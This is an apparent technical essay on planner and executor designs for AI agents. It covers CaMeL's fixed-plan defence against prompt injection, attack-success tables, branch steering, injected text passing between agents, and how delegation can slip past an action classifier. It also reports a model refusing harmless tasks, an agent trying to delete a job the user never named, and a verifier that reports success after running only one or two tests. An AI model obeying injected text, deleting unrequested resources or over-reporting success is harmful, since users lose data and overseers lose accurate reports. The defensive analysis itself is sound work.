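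A sensible policy for `send_email` would allow the call if the recipient is on a list of people who may read the attachment, and otherwise ask the user. The attacker isn't on the list, so the interpreter stops before step 4 and asks. The policy would also stop an email to a new client whose genuine address isn't on the list, because it can't distinguish an altered note from an unaltered one. But the user can then judge the actual address, which didn't appear in the plan.

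Such questions help only if they are rare enough for people to read them. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's list of limitations, which includes user fatigue from too many questions and the work of writing and maintaining policies. The paper also says that prompt injection is not fully solved.

Branches create a subtler problem. Suppose the program sends the report to the client if the notes call it final, and to the user's manager if they don't. Both addresses come from the user, so both look trustworthy, but anyone who can edit the notes can choose which address the report goes to. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' criticism that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some such dependencies and leave a value marked as trusted when it shouldn't be.

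### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that measures both how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) and 35 goals that an attacker might have. Pairing each task with every attack goal in its setting gives

$$40 \times 14 + 16 \times 9 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 = 949$$

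attacked tasks.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" this benchmark. Later tests support that claim on security but show a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks got past an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, but that the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

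Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL more directly. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. This barely changed the difficulty for undefended models, which completed an average of 71.7% of tasks in the new arrangement and 71.0% in the original. They then ran CaMeL inside every agent.

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
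|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

With the plan fixed in advance, GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks, while GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 13 percentage points. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning in advance, although on a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and Fable 5 lost 21.

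Most of the failures happened because the program was fixed before any data arrived. An ordinary agent can make another lookup when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. In some runs on the industrial benchmark, an agent asked for data from one period, received data from a nearby period, and continued as if the data were correct. The planner also has to write code to read tool output it has not yet seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

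The few attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. The orchestrator copied text from a web page into its instructions for a second agent, whose planner treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a version called multi-CaMeL, which passes such text through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. No attack succeeded against it, but completion rates fell further, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

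These runs used no data policies, so nothing would have stopped the report from going to the altered address. The near-zero attack rates therefore mostly reflect attacks that needed the agent to take an extra action. Attacks that falsify data are harder to stop. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0% with only CaMeL's separation of models, 23.1% with ordinary data tracking, and never with strict tracking that also covered branches.

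### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

CaMeL's policies rely on tools with clear meanings. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots mostly clicks on coordinates, and the same click could log the user in or delete a file. Its planner also can't know in advance whether the browser is open or a cookie banner is in the way.

Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program that anticipates these possibilities. At each point, the program has a quarantined model describe the screen, tests a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes the matching branch. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in the longer programs were fallbacks that didn't run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier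 models. Smaller open models improved by up to 19%, so the detailed plan apparently also helped them complete tasks.

Branch steering is a bigger danger for screen-based agents, because almost every branch depends on how a model interprets a screenshot. An advertisement that looks like a cookie banner could get the agent to click on it without adding any steps to the program. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to check the first one's interpretation. They expect any such defence for these agents to be probabilistic.

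*CaMeLoT* also extends CaMeL, adding temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Before the plan runs, a program can check it against those rules, much as a validator could check the plan for the column rename.

### Resistant models without a fixed plan

In the table, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's usefulness by 13 points and stopped no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. If recent models ignore planted instructions anyway, a builder might reasonably prefer to keep the loop.

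The best evidence for that view comes from tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July, none of which had a fixed plan. A successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed fraud or done similar harm.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
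|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass permissions | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode adds an action classifier and scans tool results for planted instructions, but the bypass figure shows that the Claude models resisted almost as well without these defences. Anthropic notes that the tests left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

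These results are impressive, but they are weaker than a structural guarantee. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, and nobody had adapted them to the newer models. Almost a fifth of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, so they weren't weak. But someone who could keep rewording an attack until it worked on Opus 5 would probably do better than 0.09%, and these tests don't measure how much better.

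Results on fixed attacks often look too good for this reason. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that a fixed set of attacks often greatly overstated how well the defences worked. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5's result of zero as evidence of general resistance. They cite a large public competition in which some attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

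The number of tests matters as well. When an event never happens in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 720 trials that is 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are far from independent, and if we count only the 72 scenarios, the limit rises to about 4%. An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.09% chance, a thousand attempts would succeed at least once with probability

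$$1 - 0.9991^{1000} \approx 59\%.$$

A fixed plan doesn't have this weakness. As long as the interpreter works correctly and only trusted text reaches the planner, an attacker can't add a tool call, however many wordings they try.

Neither approach helps much with the altered address. A model trained to ignore planted instructions has no particular reason to distrust the address, because an email address in a set of notes isn't an instruction. Only a check on where the address came from, or a user who recognises that it's wrong, would stop the email. I expect that check to be worth some lost usefulness for an assistant that sends money or confidential files. A resistant model in an ordinary loop is probably enough for an agent that edits code in a sandbox with no secrets or network access.

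### Tasks that need reading before planning

How much a planner can fix in advance depends on the request. Most of these examples come from the design-patterns paper:

| Request | What the planner can fix before reading | What the data decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Send today's schedule to my boss" (address known) | Both steps and the recipient | The text of the email |
| "Send the report to the address in the meeting notes" | All four steps | The recipient |
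| "Tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week" | A loop that sends one message to each person | Who they are and how many |
| "Which product has the better sales outlook?" | One database query and a chart | Whether that query was enough to answer the question |
| "Do what this email asks" | Reading the email | Everything after that |

Email and calendar assistants lose little from a fixed plan, because their choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what a message contains. A database agent loses more, because it can still run a query and plot the answer but can no longer look at the result and decide to try a different table.

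The last request can't work under a fixed plan, since the steps themselves are in the untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of keeping the planner away from the data. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often on such requests, where the user lets the text the agent reads determine its actions. A fixed plan therefore can't protect the tasks that most need protection. The user can regain some protection by being more specific, for example by asking for a summary of the email and then choosing what to do.

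Much of coding is close to that last row, because an agent that fixes a bug has to read the code, run it and decide what to look at next. In the design-patterns paper's safest design for coding agents, a quarantined model converts third-party documentation into a bare list of functions in a strict format, which might, for example, limit names to 30 characters. The coding agent then never receives the explanations or examples, which are often the most useful part of the documentation.

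The plan modes of today's coding agents don't provide control-flow integrity, because the agent explores the repository before it writes the plan. Malicious text in the repository could therefore add a step to the plan, and only the developer's review could stop it. The original five-step plan for the column rename names no files, so a planner could avoid this problem by writing it from the request alone.

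That still leaves the migration script, which the agent writes after reading the repository. CaMeL's tags would mark the script as coming from the repository whether or not anyone had tampered with it, so a policy based on them would have to require confirmation every time. The developer would learn more from a dry run on a copy of staging.

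## One agent or an orchestrator with workers

A planner can pass its steps to several executors instead of one. In the most common arrangement, an orchestrator agent divides the task among other agents, called workers or subagents. Each worker runs its own agent loop in its own context and reports back when it finishes. The orchestrator is in effect a planner that replans after each round of reports. Dividing the work can save time, keep each context short and apply more computation to a hard problem, but each worker has only the information that the orchestrator gives it and that it gathers itself.

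### How an orchestrator runs a task

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. It works in five steps:

1. The lead agent reads the question, works out an approach and saves its plan outside the context window, since the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
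2. It starts several workers, often three to five at once, and writes an instruction for each.
3. Each worker searches, judges what it finds, adjusts its searches and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and either starts more workers or ends the search.
5. A separate agent goes through the report and adds the citations.

Writing the instructions was difficult. At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now recommends that every instruction include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.

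Early versions also started as many as 50 workers for a simple question, so the lead agent's prompt now includes rules for matching effort to the question. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might take two to four workers, and complex research might take more than ten.

In the 2025 system, the lead agent waited for each batch of workers to finish before it did anything else. It couldn't redirect a worker that had misunderstood, and the workers couldn't consult each other.

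### Two workers rename a column

Suppose an orchestrator divides the column rename between two workers who start at the same time.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Change the application code to use `customer_id`" | "Write a migration that moves `orders` to `customer_id`" |
| Unstated assumption | The old column will disappear | Older programs must keep working for a while |
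| Result | New orders fill in only `customer_id` | The script adds `customer_id`, copies the values across and keeps `cust_id` as a required column |
| Worker's own tests | Pass, on a database built from the edited code | Pass, because both columns hold the right numbers |

Each worker made a reasonable choice. Developers often keep an old column during a changeover so that nothing breaks. But when the workers' results are combined, the database rejects every new order because it still requires a value that the code no longer supplies.

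Tests on the combined work would probably reveal the conflict, provided the orchestrator runs them before anyone migrates staging. The orchestrator could also have prevented the conflict by telling both workers what would happen to the old column, but only if it had recognised in advance that this mattered. A single agent that wrote the migration first would have had its own script in context when it started on the code.

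### Anthropic and Cognition in June 2025

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that conflicts like this make systems with parallel workers fragile. His example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them.

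Yan draws two principles from this. The first is that agents should share the full record of their work as well as their messages. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, which do damage when they conflict. He advises builders to rule out by default any design that violates either. The simplest design that satisfies both is one agent working through the task in order. If the task outgrows the agent's context window, another model can compress the history.

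Sharing context alone wouldn't have made the rename succeed. Nobody had discussed what to do with the old column, so both workers could have read the developer's whole conversation and still not known. *Why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) explains that workers with full context can still choose conflicting styles and interfaces when they run in parallel.

Yan also gives an example in which developers had already merged the planner and executor. In 2024, many coding agents used a large model to describe an edit in words and a small model to rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, and by 2025 a single model more often did both jobs.

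Anthropic published its account of the research system the next day. On an internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the companies among its workers and got the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

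According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic believes multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent given four times as many tokens might have achieved part of the 90.2% gain, so that figure doesn't show how much dividing the work helped.

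The two companies disagreed less than Yan's title suggests. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan approved of how Claude Code's subagents worked that June. The subagents usually answered a question for the main agent without writing code, and never ran in parallel with it.

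### What the two companies have said since

In April 2026, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs now worked at Cognition. In most of them, one agent does all the writing while others advise or criticize. He still calls unstructured swarms of agents "mostly a distraction". Large groups of agents have built a web browser and a C compiler in well-known demonstrations, but he points out that those projects had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

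His best example is Devin Review, which finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that the reviewer did best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand. It then has to work out what the code does without relying on the coder's assumptions, and its shorter context contains less to distract it. This seems to contradict his first principle, but the reviewer doesn't write code, so its choices can't conflict with the coder's. The coding agent still has the user's instructions and uses them to decide which reported bugs to fix.

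A second design lets a cheap model ask an expensive one for advice. The results were disappointing with Cognition's own SWE-1.5 as the cheap model, because it wasn't good at recognising when it needed help or working out what to ask. Pairing two frontier models worked better.

Cognition also lets a manager Devin divide large tasks among child Devins, which presumably write code in parallel. Yan describes problems like those in the rename example. Managers give overly detailed instructions without enough context on the code, and agents act as if their children had information that nobody gave them. The children also don't share discoveries with one another by default, so worker B wouldn't have told worker A that it was keeping the old column.

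Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, is more cautious and advises starting with one agent. It reports that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks and often took longer overall. The guide recommends them when one subtask would fill the context with irrelevant material, when subtasks can run in parallel, or when an agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions.

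In its guide, Anthropic advises against dividing coding work by role. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic specifically warns against separating the planning, implementation and testing of one feature, because all three need the same context. This is a reason not to put the planner and executor in separate contexts, but it doesn't apply to a plan mode in which one agent does both.

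Anthropic makes an exception for a verifier that only runs tests and reports the results. The main risk is that the verifier runs one or two tests and reports success, so its instructions should require the whole test suite. Unlike Yan, Anthropic considers a code reviewer's lack of context a handicap. Neither company published a comparison of reviewers with and without that context.

### Results by type of task

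The most systematic comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind LLMCompiler). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four multi-agent arrangements, with the same tools and prompts. The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements. The independent workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.

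| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Orchestrator and workers | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | 21% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
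| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

With each benchmark weighted equally, the average is 45.5% for one agent and 44.0% for an orchestrator with workers, but the gap varies widely between tasks. In the financial research, one worker could read the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator could combine their reports. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting to three separate workers, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

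Letting the workers talk to each other without an orchestrator helped a little on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and Workbench (66.4%). On PlanCraft, every multi-agent arrangement did much worse than the single agent.

The small differences in the coding results could be due to chance. Each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 SWE-bench problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, though averaging over eight models reduces it. Oota and colleagues' hierarchical executor, which also used workers, beat the plain loop on SWE-bench, but they did not compare the two at equal computation.

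Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This cut-off fits SWE-bench, but on Terminal-Bench the single agent scored well below 45% and adding an orchestrator still hurt performance. The statistics behind the cut-off are also weak. The paper calculates it from two regression terms, one for the number of agents and one for its interaction with the single agent's score. The first isn't statistically significant, and the second stops being significant when the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. A builder would do better to consider whether the task divides naturally.

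The paper reports that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. A single agent already fails more than half its tasks, so the failure rate could not even double. The multi-agent systems' task failure rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

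Kim and colleagues also varied which agents got the stronger model. On BrowseComp-Plus, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. Builders who pair an expensive planner with cheap executors to save money should also test the opposite arrangement.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

If an orchestrator's system spends several times as much as a single agent, it should do better even if the division itself adds nothing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore argues for comparing a multi-agent system with the best single agent at the same total cost, including messages. A message of $m$ tokens costs about $2m$, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If five workers each receive an instruction of 1,000 tokens and return a report of 1,000, communication costs

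$$5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 20{,}000$$

tokens on top of the work itself.

Kim and colleagues tried to equalise the budgets at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that this was an average, and that Kim and colleagues describe no limit on each attempt. The orchestrated systems averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agents, so some of the 80% gain in financial research could still come from extra computation.

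*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems equal budgets of tokens for intermediate reasoning. The single agents consistently matched or beat the multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts. The budget excluded prompts, so the tokens used to read other agents' messages didn't count.

The paper explains the result with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let $A$ be the correct answer, $E$ the evidence a worker reads and $R$ the report it writes from that evidence alone. Then

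$$I(A; R) \le I(A; E),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A report can't reveal more about the answer than the evidence did, and it usually loses something.

However, the theorem covers only how much information is available, and a model may use a long context badly. In an example from the later Anthropic guide, a customer-support agent has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. A worker can read more than 2,000 tokens of order history and return the 50 to 100 that matter. The report contains less information, but the main agent may reason better with it. The decision to use a worker therefore depends on whether someone can say in advance what the report should include. An order's status and date are easy to specify, but the worker in the rename had no reason to report its assumption about the old column.

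More workers also mean more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent on web development tasks was lowest with about eight agents, then rose with more agents because of the added coordination. Token use doesn't measure quality, so eight agents didn't necessarily produce the best applications.

### Agents that guess instead of asking

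Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. In 6.8% of the failures, an agent made a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. In others, an agent withheld information that another needed. Both happened in the rename, where worker B didn't ask about the old column or tell worker A what it had chosen.

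Redesigning the systems improved results by 9.4% in one test and 15.6% in another, so better instructions and checks can prevent some failures. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and newer ones may fail in different proportions. A single agent can guess wrongly too, so not all of the 6.8% comes from dividing the work.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a newer classification focused on how agents communicate over several rounds. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same lapses occur in successful runs.

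### How delegation makes a task look authorised

A worker normally treats the orchestrator's instruction as it would treat a user's request. This is a problem for any safeguard that checks whether the user wanted an action, such as the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic explains that inside a worker, the orchestrator's instruction is the user message, so any action it calls for looks fully authorised.

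One of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its incident log, shows how this could go wrong. A user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block that deletion, since the user never named the job and it might belong to someone else. But if an orchestrator picked the job and told a worker to delete it by name, the worker's record would begin with what looks like a user asking for exactly that deletion.

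Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task. At that point, the record still shows that an agent chose the task, and the classifier can stop the worker from starting. The classifier also checks each action as the worker takes it, then reviews the full history when the worker finishes, in case a prompt injection took over partway through. If the final review finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results. The warning may keep the orchestrator from trusting a bad report, but it can't undo actions the worker has already taken, such as deleting a table.

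The check at delegation is limited because it evaluates an instruction before the worker has done anything. If the orchestrator tells a worker to migrate staging but leaves out the colleague's demo, the task still matches the developer's request, and the classifier might well allow it. Nothing given to the worker or the classifier watching it would then show that the migration should wait. Anthropic hasn't published separate error rates for this check.

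Plan approval has the same gap, because the developer approves the plan but nobody approves the instructions the orchestrator then writes for the workers. A harness could attach the developer's original request and the approved plan to every instruction, clearly separated from the orchestrator's own text. It could also give most workers only read access, so that a badly worded or unauthorised task can do little damage. Read access to secrets would still be risky if the worker could also send data out.

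### When to divide the work

Workers are most useful for reading that can be split into independent parts. The financial research tasks split well because a worker could read the company's filings without the news summary. Some reading can't be split this way, such as when each search depends on the result of the last. One agent should do any writing in which each choice depends on the others.

For the column rename, one worker could search the repository for `cust_id`, another could search the separate repository of reporting tables, and a third could look through the queries that a team keeps in spreadsheets. All three need only read access, and each can return a list of places where the name appears. A single agent should then write the migration and decide what happens to the old column.

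Once it has made that decision, it could safely let workers edit the seventeen files in parallel, because the remaining edits are mostly mechanical. A reviewer with a fresh context could then read the combined changes. Anthropic likewise considers it reasonable to build a website's frontend and backend in parallel if a clear contract already defines how they connect.

The staging migration should stay with the agent the developer is talking to. Its context holds her actual request, including the demo, and she can still tell it to wait.

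## Why developers drop the separate planner

The agent that has the developer's request in its context should handle the staging migration, and a similar argument could be made for the other steps. Several developers have accepted that argument and removed planners, to-do lists or plan modes from their agents. Researchers and AI companies have also been training models that plan as they act, which leaves less for a separate planner to do.

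### The model already plans

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, distinguishes implicit from explicit planning. In implicit planning, the model works out each step as it goes, or plans and acts within a single response. In explicit planning, the system writes a plan of several steps, carries it out and may refine it.

Reasoning models do a lot of implicit planning. With interleaved reasoning, the harness lets the model reason between tool calls. If a test run shows six failures, the model can consider them and change its approach before its next command. A planner that ran only once, at the start, would have made its plan without those results.

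*What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes pi, a coding agent with no plan mode and no to-do list. Mario Zechner, who built pi, argues that frontier models have had so much reinforcement learning that they already understand what a coding agent is. Pi's system prompt and tool definitions together take up less than 1,000 tokens. He ran it with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times per task, and offers the result as evidence that a minimal harness can compete. He also points to Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own agent, which gives the model only a terminal session and still performs competitively with more elaborate agents.

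Pi differs from its rivals in too many ways for its score to show much about planning. Fan and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment that switched off only the planning, and their results support the Pi developer's view about strong models.

But a model that already plans may still plan badly. Zechner himself finds that models are poor at gathering all the context they need for a new feature or a bug fix, and he blames training that taught them to read only parts of files. In the column rename, a model that missed the reporting script can reason about the other files without ever mentioning it. A written plan would omit the script too, but a colleague who read the plan might remember the script.

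### What the handoff loses

An executor with its own context lacks much of what the planner learned, but merging the two doesn't entirely prevent this loss, because long sessions outgrow the context window. In October 2025, the coding agent Amp introduced "handoff", a feature that moved work into a new conversation, under the slogan "No More Compaction". Compaction means replacing a long conversation with a summary. The rebuilt version announced in May 2026 removed handoff and brought compaction back, on the grounds that current models handle it well (Amp, 2026). Amp now summarises automatically when the context window is 90% full. A single agent working on a long task therefore also continues from a summary of what it learned, which the user may not have read.

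Zechner discards context on purpose. He recommends gathering information in one session, saving the findings to a file, and starting the implementation in a fresh session that reads the file. This is a handoff from a researching agent to an executing one, even though pi has no planner. He objects to handoffs he can't inspect. When Claude Code sends a subagent to explore, he says, the user can't see what it read or missed and has little control over what the main agent told it.

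For the column rename, his method would give the developer a file listing the 41 matches and the places the agent searched. She could add the reporting script before any editing began. The fresh session would start without the agent's earlier mistakes, but also without its useful observations, so the method works only if someone checks that the file contains everything necessary for the next session.

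### How training absorbs the planner

A developer can train a planner separately, as Erdogan and colleagues did for Plan-and-Act, by having it imitate good plans. The alternative is to let one model attempt whole tasks with tools and reward it for the outcome. An attempt, or episode, consists of everything the model writes, including its reasoning and tool calls, together with the results that come back. If $R$ is the reward at the end and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens the model wrote, the simplest training rule changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

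$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid \text{everything before } y_i)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token. In words, the rule makes every token in a successful episode more likely. Practical methods also compare each result with what the model could have expected to achieve, so that an ordinary success on an easy task counts for little.

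The rule applies equally to planning and acting. Suppose a model attempts the column rename eight times in a test environment and the tests pass on three attempts. Training makes the choices in those three attempts more likely, whether a choice was a sentence about what to do next, a search for SQL built at run time or a decision to abandon an approach after an error. Nobody has to label which choices were planning. The model also learns to plan for an executor with exactly its own abilities, so it avoids the mismatch that made Erdogan and colleagues' web agent perform worse when they gave it an untrained planner.

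OpenAI trained its deep research agent on whole browsing tasks, and Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi-Researcher. In each system, one model decides what to search for, reads the results and changes direction. Anthropic's Research feature instead uses a lead agent to divide the question among workers.

The formula doesn't require a single model, since a developer could reward a planner and an executor for the same outcome. With one model, though, the developer doesn't have to design an interface or keep two models compatible.

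The safety weakness of training on outcomes is that the model learns to plan for whatever the reward measures, and asking permission before a risky step normally adds nothing to the reward. For example, if the test environment uses a throwaway database, an attempt that deletes a table and rebuilds it can score as well as one that never touched the table.

### Planning at every step, or only when it helps

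Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained one model to decide for itself when a new plan was worth writing. At each step the model outputs an action, and it may put a plan in front of it. The latest plan stays in the context until the model replaces it. They reason that replanning pays when the expected gain from a new plan, compared with keeping the old one, exceeds the cost:

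$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c_t, p_{\text{old}})\right] > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

Here $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from its current context $c_t$ with a given plan $p$. The last term is the harm from changing course too often. Paglieri and colleagues model it as $C_{\text{noise}} = k f (1 - Q)$, which grows with the frequency of planning $f$ and shrinks as the average quality of the plans $Q$ improves. During training they penalize the model only for the tokens in its plans, because erratic replanning already lowers the task reward, and delay does no harm in games that pause while the model thinks.

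The first experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, without additional training, in two environments: Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and a maze-like search task where the agent sees only its surroundings. The model either never planned, planned at every step, or planned once every two, four, eight or more steps. In both environments, it did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the search task, it also doubled back most often when it planned at every step. Telling the model to plan "only when necessary" didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never.

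Erdogan and colleagues found the opposite for web tasks, where rewriting the plan after every action raised the success rate by ten points. The noise formula may explain why the two results differ. Their planner had been trained, so its plans were probably better and frequent changes probably did less harm. Each click also brings up a new page, so plans become outdated sooner.

Paglieri and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to play Crafter. The first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the 70B model planned every two to twelve steps. The second learned from the same games with the plans deleted. Both copies were then trained further on Crafter with reinforcement learning, and the one that had learned with plans did significantly better.

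Without the imitation stage, the result reversed. A model that could plan did worse after reinforcement learning than one that only acted. So rewarding outcomes isn't always enough to teach planning, at least at this model size, and a model may first need examples of useful planning.

The 8B model slightly outscored the 70B model, 0.387 to 0.379, while using 85% fewer tokens. Only the 8B model had been trained on the game, which makes the comparison less impressive.

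A higher penalty on planning tokens made the trained model write fewer and shorter plans with little loss in performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to internalise its planning, reasoning in its weights instead of writing plans down. Alternatively, many of the plans may have stopped being useful. The scores fit both explanations, and in either case the user has less of the model's planning to read.

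They argue for keeping explicit plans anyway, because people can use them to steer the agent. When a person wrote the plans, the trained agent completed the game Crafter by collecting diamonds. No agent had completed it alone. In one example, the person told the agent to enter a cave and seal itself in with a stone block for the night, a tactic that never appeared in the training runs. Models that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning followed such plans less reliably.

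The agent followed its own plans less closely. A language model used as a judge rated only 20% of them as completed and 41% as appropriately replaced. Changing plans is sensible in a game where a skeleton may appear at any moment, but anyone who approved these plans would mostly have approved things the agent never finished.

Three papers from 2026 also keep planning as a distinct activity without requiring a separate component for it, though they differ on how far ahead to plan. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains agents to start with a rough overall plan and add detail according to the complexity of the task. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats flexible planning as a skill to be learned in training, and warns that models trained only by imitation often memorise the runs they have seen. *When to Plan* (2026) studies how an agent can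 learn to choose between reacting and deliberating.

### Time and tokens

Amp's *TODOs Are Done* explains why the company removed its agent's to-do list in January 2026, less than eight months after switching it on for everyone. The list had helped keep earlier models on track, but Opus 4.5 could follow its own work without one, and writing the list took time and tokens.

Amp published no measurements. In the best available ones, from Fan and colleagues, a maintained plan made the two strongest models tested cheaper to run on SWE-bench. Opus 4.5 may behave differently, but it isn't safe to assume that a plan costs more than it saves.

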